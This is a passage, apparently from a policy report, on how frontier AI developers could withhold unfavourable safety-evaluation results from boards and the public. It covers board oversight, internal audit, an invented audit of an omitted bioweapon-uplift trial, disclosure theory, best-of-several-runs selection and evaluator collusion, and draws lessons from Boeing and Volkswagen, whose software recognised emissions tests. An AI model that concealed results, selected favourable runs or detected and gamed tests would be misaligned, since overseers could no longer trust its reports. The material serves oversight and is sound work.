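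| Company | Who approves a release | Who oversees them | Can the overseers stop a release? | How staff can get past executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes | Separate channel for complaints about senior executives; hotline run by an outside provider |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, with a safety and risk committee; Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board can; its approval is required only in some cases | A director receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer; no separate channel found for complaints about other senior executives |
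| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "governance function" | Internal councils; no board committee named | Not publicly known | Separate channel for complaints about senior executives |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Board of directors | Not specified | Hotline run by an outside provider, but planned AI safety reports also go to the Chief AI Officer |

OpenAI has described the power to stop a release most clearly. In a 2024 update on its safety practices, it gave the committee authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It also named Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair, so at least one member could question a test on technical grounds. But the committee relies on executives' briefings unless someone else reports a problem, and OpenAI's whistleblowing policy has a gap in protecting people who do. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2 out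 of 10 for protecting people who report that safety results were suppressed or evaluators deceived, while Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored 10. These scores assess written policies and survey answers, not how a company treats people who complain.

Shareholder lawsuits are also a poor fit for OpenAI's committee, because it belongs to a nonprofit that has no shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit instead.

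According to the index, it is unclear whether Anthropic's board or trust can veto a risk report that the executives have approved. Under Delaware law, a board can overrule its chief executive on any business decision, including a release, but Anthropic's board would be reversing a decision the executives had already made.

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can elect and remove a majority of the directors, who could do so. That majority depends on the seventh director. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will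 probably control.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven co-founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the company's registration document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust and the founders disagreed over a withheld safety result, the trust could quickly replace three directors but might not be able to get a majority.

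Anthropic's directors would also need others to tell them whether an evaluation was sound. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names two members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has long experience of testing risky products for regulators. But neither man made his career in AI research.

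Google DeepMind and Meta have published much less about who can stop a release. Google DeepMind's framework allows an external release only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The index could not establish which body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer oversees the testing and approves the release. In mid-2026 Meta was still developing a procedure for anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. These reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so the Chief AI Officer would receive even a report that accused him or her of hiding a result. Both boards may hear more in private than these documents describe.

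### Internal audit as the board's own source

Schuett warns that executives may tell the board only what they think it wants to hear. Internal audit would give directors another source of information. If a chief risk officer reported that a model was below the danger threshold, the chief audit executive, who leads the audit team, would tell the board how far to trust the method behind that report. The team could also take whistleblowers' complaints. Because it is inside the company, an employee could show it dangerous technical details without leaking them.

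When Schuett wrote, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit team, though he had only public information. The EU's code of practice now asks signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management works, with support from internal audit. The index still found no audit function in Google DeepMind's or Meta's safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework provides for independent audits of security controls. Anthropic commits to an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures, so a reviewer could approve a process that reached the wrong conclusion.

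Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work into three levels:

- Model-level audits check whether evaluations reveal what a model can really do and whether its safeguards work.
- System-level audits check the surrounding machinery, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response.
- Governance-level audits check whether the right people made a decision with the right information.

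Governance audits cost the least and their findings last longest, but auditors can approve a process that looks sound and relies on bad information. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies, yet it left a known software flaw unpatched. An audit for withheld safety results has to combine levels, because auditors can find out what directors should have read but didn't only by comparing the minutes with the test records.

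For staffing, the paper favours a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the company and can work within its security systems, while outsiders add technical skill and credibility. Outsourcing the whole audit function spreads sensitive material more widely, and although it looks more independent, the provider may want to sell the company consulting services.

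How often to audit is harder to settle. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so three releases could happen between annual audits. They recommend auditing at least yearly, and more often after a serious incident or for the highest risks. Unscheduled reviews could provide limited assurance within six to eight weeks, and automated checks could run continuously.

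Auditors need interviews, incident records and raw results to establish what a company did, because policies, organisation charts and descriptions of test methods show only what it intended to do. The paper suggests letting auditors examine the most sensitive material in monitored rooms, without copying it. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check. An audit for missing results rarely needs the model's weights, which are the most dangerous material to share, so security is a weaker reason for refusing this kind of audit than for refusing a full technical one.

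### Auditing one release decision

Suppose the company that left its novice trial out of the system card also left it out of the board paper. The directors allowed the release after reading in that paper that the model gave novices "no significant help" with tasks relevant to biological weapons. The board's audit committee now asks internal audit to review the decision. The company and its figures are invented, but Gomez and colleagues list much of the evidence and several of the checks.

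The auditors request the safety framework, the unredacted board minutes and every draft of the board paper. They also request the test plan, the raw results, and records of computing jobs and of payments to outside laboratories. They take these directly from the company's systems where possible, because a manager who hid a result from the board could also leave it out of a folder prepared for the auditors.

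Next they compare the number of evaluations planned, run and reported. The plan lists 12 biological evaluations, but the computing and payment records show that the team started 13. One crashed and 12 produced results, but the board paper describes 10. One of the two missing results came from a faulty test, which the team later fixed and reran, and the board paper includes the corrected result. The other came from the novice trial, which the auditors find through the company's payments to 80 participants.

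In the raw data, 14 of the 40 novices who used the model completed the tasks, compared with 5 of the 40 who worked without it. An early draft of the board paper included these figures. A later draft replaced them with a sentence about the automated tests.

The auditors then separately interview the researcher who ran the trial, the employee who edited the draft and a member of the company's safety advisory panel, with no managers present. The researcher considers the trial sound. The editor says that a vice-president thought it was too small and wanted to repeat it after the launch. The panel member has never heard of the trial. The auditors can report that the directors approved a release without seeing a completed result that bore directly on the company's danger threshold, or knowing that staff disagreed about it. They don't have to decide whether 80 participants were enough to report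 this.

In two further checks from the paper, the auditors compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released models to make sure they are the same version, and search the minutes for earlier releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety objections.

The auditors' finding goes to the board with a risk rating, its likely consequences, a recommendation, management's response and the name of the person responsible for fixing the problem. The auditors might recommend that every board paper list all the tests the team started and give a reason for any result left out. The vice-president can dispute the finding in the response but should have no power to delete it.

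This audit worked because the trial left payment records. If a researcher had spent an evening questioning the model on a laptop and saved nothing, the auditors would have had no records to count, and an interview would have been their best chance of learning about the test.

### Expertise, capture and delay

Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Bringing in outside experts would also help. The shortage matters most when an auditor has to judge the quality of an evaluation. Finding a missing evaluation mostly takes ordinary audit skills, such as matching records and interviewing people.

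Management's capture of internal auditors is harder to fix. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors who are independent on paper, and he recommends outside auditors as a complement. Gomez and colleagues add that staff who move into audit should wait before checking controls they helped design. A direct reporting line to the board does little to protect the audit team's independence if the chief executive hires, pays and dismisses the chief audit executive. Even a well-protected audit team is limited by what its board is willing to do, which is a particular concern where founders strongly influence who sits on the board.

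Audits can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months by exposing flaws in the risk assessment. He argues that rushing can cost a company more, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example shows that investors punish embarrassing errors, but not that they would reward more careful testing for biological risks. It would be better to do most of the audit between releases. If software continuously compared the tests started with the tests reported, the check before a launch could be short.

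According to Schuett, studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good audit teams, so these studies don't establish how much the audits themselves achieve.

### What a stock listing adds

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it became subject to rules that already covered Alphabet and Meta. The most relevant of these rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

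A listed company must have an audit committee of independent directors, although a newly listed company gets up to a year to comply fully. The committee hires, pays and oversees the external auditor of the company's accounts. KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption for "controlled companies" to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. That exemption does not cover the audit committee.

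The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They confirm that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement. They also confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud by managers with a significant role in those controls. Knowingly signing a false certification is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison in the worst cases.

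The audit committee must also set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, including a confidential, anonymous channel for employees. The act also protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, and the US Supreme Court held in 2014 that this protection extends to employees of a listed company's contractors. An outside evaluator not protected by SB 53 might therefore have some protection under the older law if hiding the result also misled investors.

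These rules work better for accounts than for safety tests. Accounting standards define revenue and debt, and an external auditor checks the figures every year against contracts and bank records. No comparable standard defines a complete set of AI safety evaluations. The executives' certification covers the whole report, but securities law does not require the report to include every evaluation. Whether a result is material depends on its importance to investors. A result that delays a major launch could easily be material, while one that mainly endangers people outside the company might not be.

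In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that omitting information violates the main rule against misleading investors only if the omission makes another statement misleading. The rules for share offerings are stricter, because a company can be liable for leaving out facts that the law required in its registration document.

A company that makes reassuring statements has less protection. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for saying its risks had not materially changed when it had already discovered a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company could face a similar claim if it described a danger as hypothetical after its own tests had demonstrated that danger.

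A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to enforce Anthropic's legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against the public good. To bring such a suit against an unlisted Delaware company, shareholders need to hold 2% of its shares, which for Anthropic would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the offering. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Shareholders would still need evidence, and employees are the most likely to have it. An Anthropic evaluator who learned of a suppressed test could write to the audit committee, but would have the strongest claim to protection under Sarbanes-Oxley if the complaint explained how the omission had misled investors.

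## What theory predicts about withheld results

Economists have asked whether a company would publish a bad safety result even without the threat of legal punishment. Their best-known answer, from 1981, is that almost every company would, because silence makes people suspect something worse. That argument depends on outsiders knowing that the company has a result, and they often don't know this about AI safety evaluations.

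### Why silence can look worse than a bad result

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by revealing the true number.

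The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose models score anywhere from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), with every score equally likely. If all companies stayed silent, outsiders would assume each model scored 0.5, the average, so companies with better scores would publish them. The remaining silent companies would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and so on until only companies with the worst score had nothing to gain by publishing.

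Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data and may conceal them but never misreport them. The argument needs several assumptions:

- The company knows its result, and outsiders know that it does.
- The company cannot lie.
- Publishing and checking a result cost nothing.
- The company always gains when outsiders think its product is better.
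- Outsiders assume the worst when they hear nothing, and act on it.

California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk roughly meets the theory's requirement of a rule against lying, although a $1 million fine may not deter every lie. The requirement that claims be verifiable is harder to meet. Grossman excludes claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because a third party can't easily verify them. A company's claim that its safeguards sufficiently reduce a risk is closer to the doctor's claim than to a count of apples, which anyone can check.

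Publishing can also hurt a company, for example by delaying a launch. If that harm equals 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, a company will hide every score below 0.2, even when everyone knows it has a score. A company with exactly 0.2 would end up with 0.1 whether it published and got its score minus the harm, or stayed silent and was assumed to have the average of the hidden scores.

Companies usually want to look safe, but a company may have commercial reasons to announce that its model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold, because skill at hacking can be a selling point.

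The assumption that the audience will penalise silence is the hardest to defend. Grossman's buyer pays less for a box when the seller's silence looks suspicious. But a firm buying a coding assistant may not care whether the same model could help someone grow a pathogen, since other people would bear most of the harm. A regulator would care, but SB 53 doesn't let California penalise a company merely because its silence looks suspicious. Laboratory experiments can test whether readers are as suspicious of silence as the theory assumes.

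Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute when buyers can't verify quality, because a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns probably expects some. An AI company could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes. But the promise would be worth little if a catastrophe cost more than the company owned.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether a test took place

Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect any concealment. Someone reading a system card can't verify such a statement, so a missing result might mean that the test went badly or that nobody ran it.

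When managers disclose nothing, investors cannot be sure whether they know nothing or know something bad, so managers can publish good results and withhold the worst. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this doubt to explain why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the company's earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

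Take the scores from 0 to 1 again, and suppose that a company has a score with probability p. It hides any score below a cut-off t. Two kinds of company are then silent. A share 1 − p have no score, and their models average 0.5. A share p·t are hiding scores, which average t/2. Outsiders' best estimate for a silent company is therefore

[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·t]

A company whose score is exactly t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives

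p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

| Chance that a company has a result | Scores it hides | Share of silent companies that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 80% | Below 0.31 | 55% |
| 95% | Below 0.18 | 78% |

If there is a 50% chance that a company ran the test, a company whose model scores 0.05 can stay silent and outsiders will treat the score as 0.41. This hurts companies that ran no test, because outsiders mark them down from 0.5 to 0.41. At 95%, a company can hide only scores below 0.18, so proof that a test took place reduces what a company can hide. Investigators can use the last column, which shows that the more routine a test is, the more likely it is that a missing result means concealment.

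Announcing a review therefore has some value even if its findings stay secret. One option in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lets a developer block an outside reviewer's findings but still makes the review's purpose and dates public. Readers would at least know there was a review to ask about, and developers might accept this more readily than full publication.

Proof that a test took place is weaker evidence of a withheld result if the test could plausibly have failed to work. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI evaluations crash often enough for a company to hide bad results in the same way, so outsiders need to know both that each test began and how it ended.

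Loosely worded promises create similar doubt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines Google DeepMind's stated aim of sharing "relevant information" with governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. If a government hears nothing, it can't tell whether no model reached that level or whether the company judged that its safeguards had dealt with the risk.

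News from outside a company can prompt it to publish a result it was withholding. Jung and Kwon describe managers who respond to independent bad news by revealing that the truth is less bad than investors feared. Suppose p is 50% and an outside study establishes that a model's score can't be higher than 0.6. The cut-off falls from 0.41 to about 0.25, so a company that would have withheld a score of 0.3 now publishes it.

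In this simple model, luck determines whether a company has a result, which fits AI poorly because companies choose their tests. With p at 50%, a company that tests and may hide the result can expect outsiders to treat it as a 0.59 on average, compared with 0.41 if it doesn't test, so it has a reason to test. If the law forced it to publish every result, and outsiders could see who had tested, both figures would be 0.5. The company would then do better not to test if testing cost money or a bad score could delay a launch. A rule requiring companies to report every test therefore works better alongside a list of required tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) outlines but does not run a simulation in which a regulator exposes companies' internal results and the companies choose between disclosure and window-dressing.

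### Picking the best of several runs

A model can respond differently each time it takes a test, so a company can truthfully report that a model passed a run of a safety test it often fails. If a model fails 30% of runs, the chance that it fails five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so it has a 99.8% chance of passing at least once. Even a model that fails 80% of runs has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Runs with identical prompts and settings may have more similar results, which would lower the chance of at least one pass.

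A reader who knows how many runs there were can correct for selective reporting. Milgrom analyses a salesman who has N results but can show only k of them, because the buyer can't absorb more. The salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. A buyer who doesn't know N can't make this correction. If every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a single score averages 0.5, while the best of five averages 0.83. A reader who sees 0.83 and doesn't know about the other four runs will overestimate the model.

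Pass/fail rules can encourage companies to retake a test until they pass. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that ordinary statistical tests do not account for the incentives of companies whose models break the rules. Suppose such a model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and passing opens a market worth $1 billion. On average, the company profits from taking the test if the fee is below $50 million. If it can take the test up to 20 times and report only a pass, its chance of passing rises to 64%.

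There is little direct evidence on how often AI companies select results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately on benchmarks for which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score and on benchmarks for which none had, then compared the estimates. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers tuned their models to the published benchmarks or reported scores selectively. This is mildly reassuring, but the method is poor at detecting a company that ran one benchmark five times and published the best score. The benchmarks also measure general ability, and outsiders can rerun many of them, while tests for help with biological weapons are much harder for outsiders to repeat.

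### What a random audit can find

An auditor with a complete log of test runs doesn't have to read all of it. Suppose a company logged 200 runs, including five unfavourable ones that it didn't report, and the auditor checks 40 at random. The chance of missing all five is

(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) × (156/196) ≈ 0.32

Suppose a company hid five of its 200 safety test runs. An auditor who checks 40 of the 200 at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one hidden run. Raising that chance to 90% would take 74 checks. If the company had hidden only one run, 40 checks would find it 20% of the time.

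Auditors are much more likely to find hidden runs if they know where to look. If all five hidden runs are among the company's 50 biology runs, and the auditor checks 40 of those, the chance of missing all five is less than 1 in 8,000. But if the company never logged the five runs, the auditor can't find them in the log, however much of it they read. Random checks therefore depend on a complete register or log, and on an auditor who can recognise an unfavourable run.

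A company that knows what an auditor will look at can neglect problems elsewhere. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an audit that publishes figures such as safety-failure rates, with random noise added to protect privacy. The audit's designer chooses which figures to publish most precisely, and the developer then adapts. The paper proves that this can create blind spots and tests a remedy, but only in a preliminary trial. Access terms that limit an evaluator to a few agreed questions raise the same concern, because the company knows in advance what the evaluator won't ask.

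Adding evaluators doesn't necessarily bring out more results. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several informed parties who each decide what to reveal. Under some conditions, when the parties lose something by hiding information, each is more willing to reveal it if the others do. When they lose something by revealing it, each has less reason to speak if another might, and adding a party can leave the audience worse off. An evaluator who could lose access to future models by publishing a bad finding is in the second situation, so protecting that evaluator might achieve more than hiring another.

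### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Directors can demand the full log, but they usually start from what the chief executive tells them. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, explain why a chief executive may tell a stricter board less. Boards both advise and monitor chief executives, so a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere.

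Suppose a chief executive values good advice at 3 and keeping control of a decision at 50. If telling a lenient board about a problem raises the chance that the board takes over the decision by 4 percentage points, the expected loss is 2, which is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive speaks up. With a strict board, the chance rises by 10 points and the expected loss is 5, so the chief executive keeps quiet.

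The 2005 working paper for the same article derives the condition exactly. The chief executive shares information when

A ≥ I × u × (b − u)

Here A is the gain from better advice, I is the board's independence from 0 to 1, u is the uncertainty that remains after the board's advice, and b is the value the chief executive places on control. Sharing the information with the board raises the chance that it takes over the decision by I × u. If it does, the chief executive loses b but regains u, because an informed board makes a better decision. If b is large enough, the chief executive never shares the information once the board's independence exceeds a certain level.

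Adams and Ferreira assume that the board does not punish a chief executive who keeps quiet, partly because directors may not know what information they need and partly because the chief executive may have nothing to report. Uncertainty about whether there is anything to report can therefore protect executives from directors, just as it lets companies hide results from investors. A log showing that a test took place would make it harder for an executive to claim that there was nothing to report.

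Adams and Ferreira argue that making a board more independent is not enough without better access to information. They also consider splitting the board in two, as in Germany. The chief executive then shares information freely with a board that only gives advice, while a separate, fully independent board monitors. The monitoring board still hears little from a chief executive who values control highly, so it needs other sources. They suggest an audit committee can play a similar role.

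Directors at AI companies do depend heavily on executives for test results. But few directors can improve a specialist team's reading of a biology test, so the chief executive may gain less from their advice than in the theoretical model, and have even less reason to share results. However, the chief executive in the model has no legal duty to speak, while officers of Delaware corporations must report serious warnings upwards. SB 53 also requires companies to give directors some reports from employees.

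Adams and Ferreira's case for friendly boards applies much less well to withheld safety results. They look for the board that is best for shareholders, and a dangerous model could harm many people who own no shares. Their emphasis on access to information suggests a better solution, which is to keep the board strict and give it an internal audit team that doesn't depend on the chief executive. They concede that it would be hard to test how much executives tell their boards.

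### When the checker sides with the company

Sending someone to check for withheld results works only if that person reports honestly. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal who wants information, a supervisor who gathers it and an agent who does the work. For a safety evaluation, these could be the board, an internal auditor or outside evaluator, and the executives who want to release the AI model.

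In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample of them for faults. The owner can't see the faults and relies on the engineer's report. If the worker and engineer can't secretly trade favours, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, and the engineer gains nothing by lying. If they can, they do best when the engineer reports few faults and they share the gain. In this extreme case, the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner would be better off not hiring an engineer.

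An evaluator might hope for favours other than money, such as another contract or early access to the next model. Tirole argues that long relationships make such bargains easier to enforce, which helps explain why organisations use consultants and why some governments move civil servants between posts. This is a reason to change evaluators regularly, but new ones need time to learn how a company's tests work.

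Boards could also pay evaluators for reporting bad news, but this would be expensive. If a finding would cost executives $5 million in bonuses, they could offer the evaluator up to that much in future work to soften it, and the board would have to offer more for an honest report. Raising the penalty on executives also raises what they would pay for silence. Illinois rules out such payments in its compulsory audits by banning fees that depend on the findings. The ban is sensible because it stops companies from paying extra for a clean report and auditors from inventing problems for a bonus. But a fixed fee gives auditors no extra pay for bad news to offset a company's offer of future work.

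Tirole notes that the owner can still use the engineer if some visible outcome reflects the parts' quality, because the engineer's pay can then depend on that outcome. This works better for faulty parts than for AI catastrophes, which may never happen even if a model is dangerous. An evaluator who softened a report on biological risk might never face evidence that the report was wrong.

The checker might also agree not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if checking is cheap and likely to produce information. Automated tests on an AI model probably meet both conditions. A trial with dozens of human novices is slow and expensive, so a board should worry more about an agreement to skip it.

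Tirole's most pessimistic result depends on the supervisor and the party being supervised being able to strike a deal easily. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that a supervisor can still be valuable when the two collude without knowing everything about each other. This holds even when nobody can verify the supervisor's information, such as an expert's opinion about whether a test was sound. Tirole also assumes that the supervisor cares only about income, but many people who evaluate AI models care about safety or their professional reputation, so his model probably overstates how easily a company could buy their silence. Tirole's model still gives boards a reason to ask for the raw transcripts along with the evaluator's opinion, so that another expert can check whether the opinion is fair.

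## How hidden results came to light in other industries

If the theory is right, a company can hide bad news most easily from a checker who relies on the company's own account. We can roughly compare this prediction with four well-documented scandals. Boeing and Volkswagen admitted that employees had deceived American regulators. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported holding €1.9 billion that turned out to be missing. General Motors failed for years to connect what its engineers and lawyers knew about a dangerous part.

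### Boeing's flight-control software

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to appeal to airlines that already flew the older 737. The MAX's larger engines saved fuel but made the nose pitch up during a sharp, fast turn, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) sets out what Boeing then told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing accepted this account as true.

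In June 2015 Boeing told the FAA that MCAS could act only in that one manoeuvre, which passenger flights would not normally perform. Boeing later extended the software's range from Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which covered nearly all flight, including the minutes around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness, but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a separate part of the FAA that decided how much extra training pilots needed.

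The FAA's evaluation group had provisionally chosen a training course that pilots could finish in a few hours on a tablet. Training in a full flight simulator would have cost airlines much more and made the aircraft harder to sell. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two men were responsible for keeping the evaluation group informed, but they did not correct its belief that MCAS worked only outside normal flight. The chief pilot asked the group to delete MCAS from its report, saying it worked only outside normal flight. The group agreed, so U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention the software.

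On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Evaluation Group learned only after the crash how wide a range of flight conditions could trigger MCAS, an automated flight-control function on the plane. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing another 157 people.

The evaluation group relied on information from Boeing employees, and Boeing stood to gain from a lenient decision. Another part of the FAA already had the correct information, so a single record of design changes, open to both groups, might have exposed the discrepancy without a confession from anyone at Boeing. Prosecutors concluded that senior management had not facilitated the deception. The two pilots' individual guilt is also less settled than Boeing's admission suggests. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical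 pilot, Mark Forkner, of fraud after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

Boeing's shareholders also blamed its directors, and in September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let them sue for a breach of the board's oversight duty. They alleged, largely from the company's own records, that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that managers had no duty to report on it at set intervals and raised it when they chose to. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the court found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that most directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The case settled for $237.5 million, so no trial tested the allegations.

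Regular safety reports would probably not have revealed a private chat between two pilots. They might have mattered more after the first crash, when the directors had over four months to find out why pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing has since created a permanent board safety committee. It also moved its engineers and technical pilots out of the business units, so they now report through the chief engineer. The second change seems at least as useful, because it separates the people who inform the regulator from the managers who sell the aircraft.

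Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing thought it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine that only takes back the gain does little to deter a company that expects not to be caught, although the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing far more in other ways.

The criminal case ended without a conviction. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. Under a new deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. An appeals court refused to revive the charge, and Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that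 the court would not reconsider its decision.

### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen managers realised that the company could not build a diesel car that would both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineers then wrote software that recognised the official speed pattern and turned the emission controls up for the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. The company and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States.

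Many people inside Volkswagen knew about the software that cheated emissions tests. Engineers objected to it in autumn 2006 and raised it with the head of engine development, who told them to continue and not get caught. Six years later, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, who each told them to destroy the document they had used in the explanation. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether the steering wheel moved, because the wheel stays still when a car is tested on rollers.

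These warnings reached managers who wanted the cars on sale, but went no further. The agreed facts describe these managers as senior employees below the management board. An engineer in that position needs a way to reach directors or a regulator without going through the managers responsible for the product.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the study. It expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The two Volkswagens among the three cars tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

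The road measurements showed that something was wrong, but not why. Californian regulators spent more than a year running further tests and asking increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In 2014 the company also issued a software update that it described as an improvement but that made the cars better at recognising tests.

Regulators eventually threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. In August 2015, managers approved a script that would have continued the deception at a meeting with California's regulators. An employee ignored instructions at the meeting and told the regulators that the cars controlled emissions differently when tested on rollers. The university's measurements had given the regulators a specific question to ask, and they could block the next year's sales if Volkswagen kept avoiding an answer.

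Volkswagen's larger, 3-litre engine allows an unusually direct comparison between trusting a company and testing its product. In March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, told Californian regulators that this engine did not have the same problem, and the regulators approved it the next day. In September, federal regulators began testing diesel cars with methods designed to catch hidden software. By 2 November they had found such software in the 3-litre engine too. Volkswagen denied this the same day, and Audi conceded it 17 days later.

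Volkswagen employees also destroyed evidence. A company lawyer warned engineers that an order to preserve records was coming and suggested they check what documents they had. Several took this as advice to delete them, and about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents. Volkswagen later recovered many, but investigators cannot count on that. They should secure copies of test records before a company learns exactly what they suspect.

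Volkswagen's penalties were heavier than Boeing's. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* also announced charges against six executives and employees. The company had to give an outside monitor access to its documents and staff for three years.

### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard processed electronic payments and in 2018 joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It attributed much of its reported profit to business that partner companies handled on its behalf. It claimed that a trustee held a large part of the proceeds in escrow accounts, which one party manages for another.

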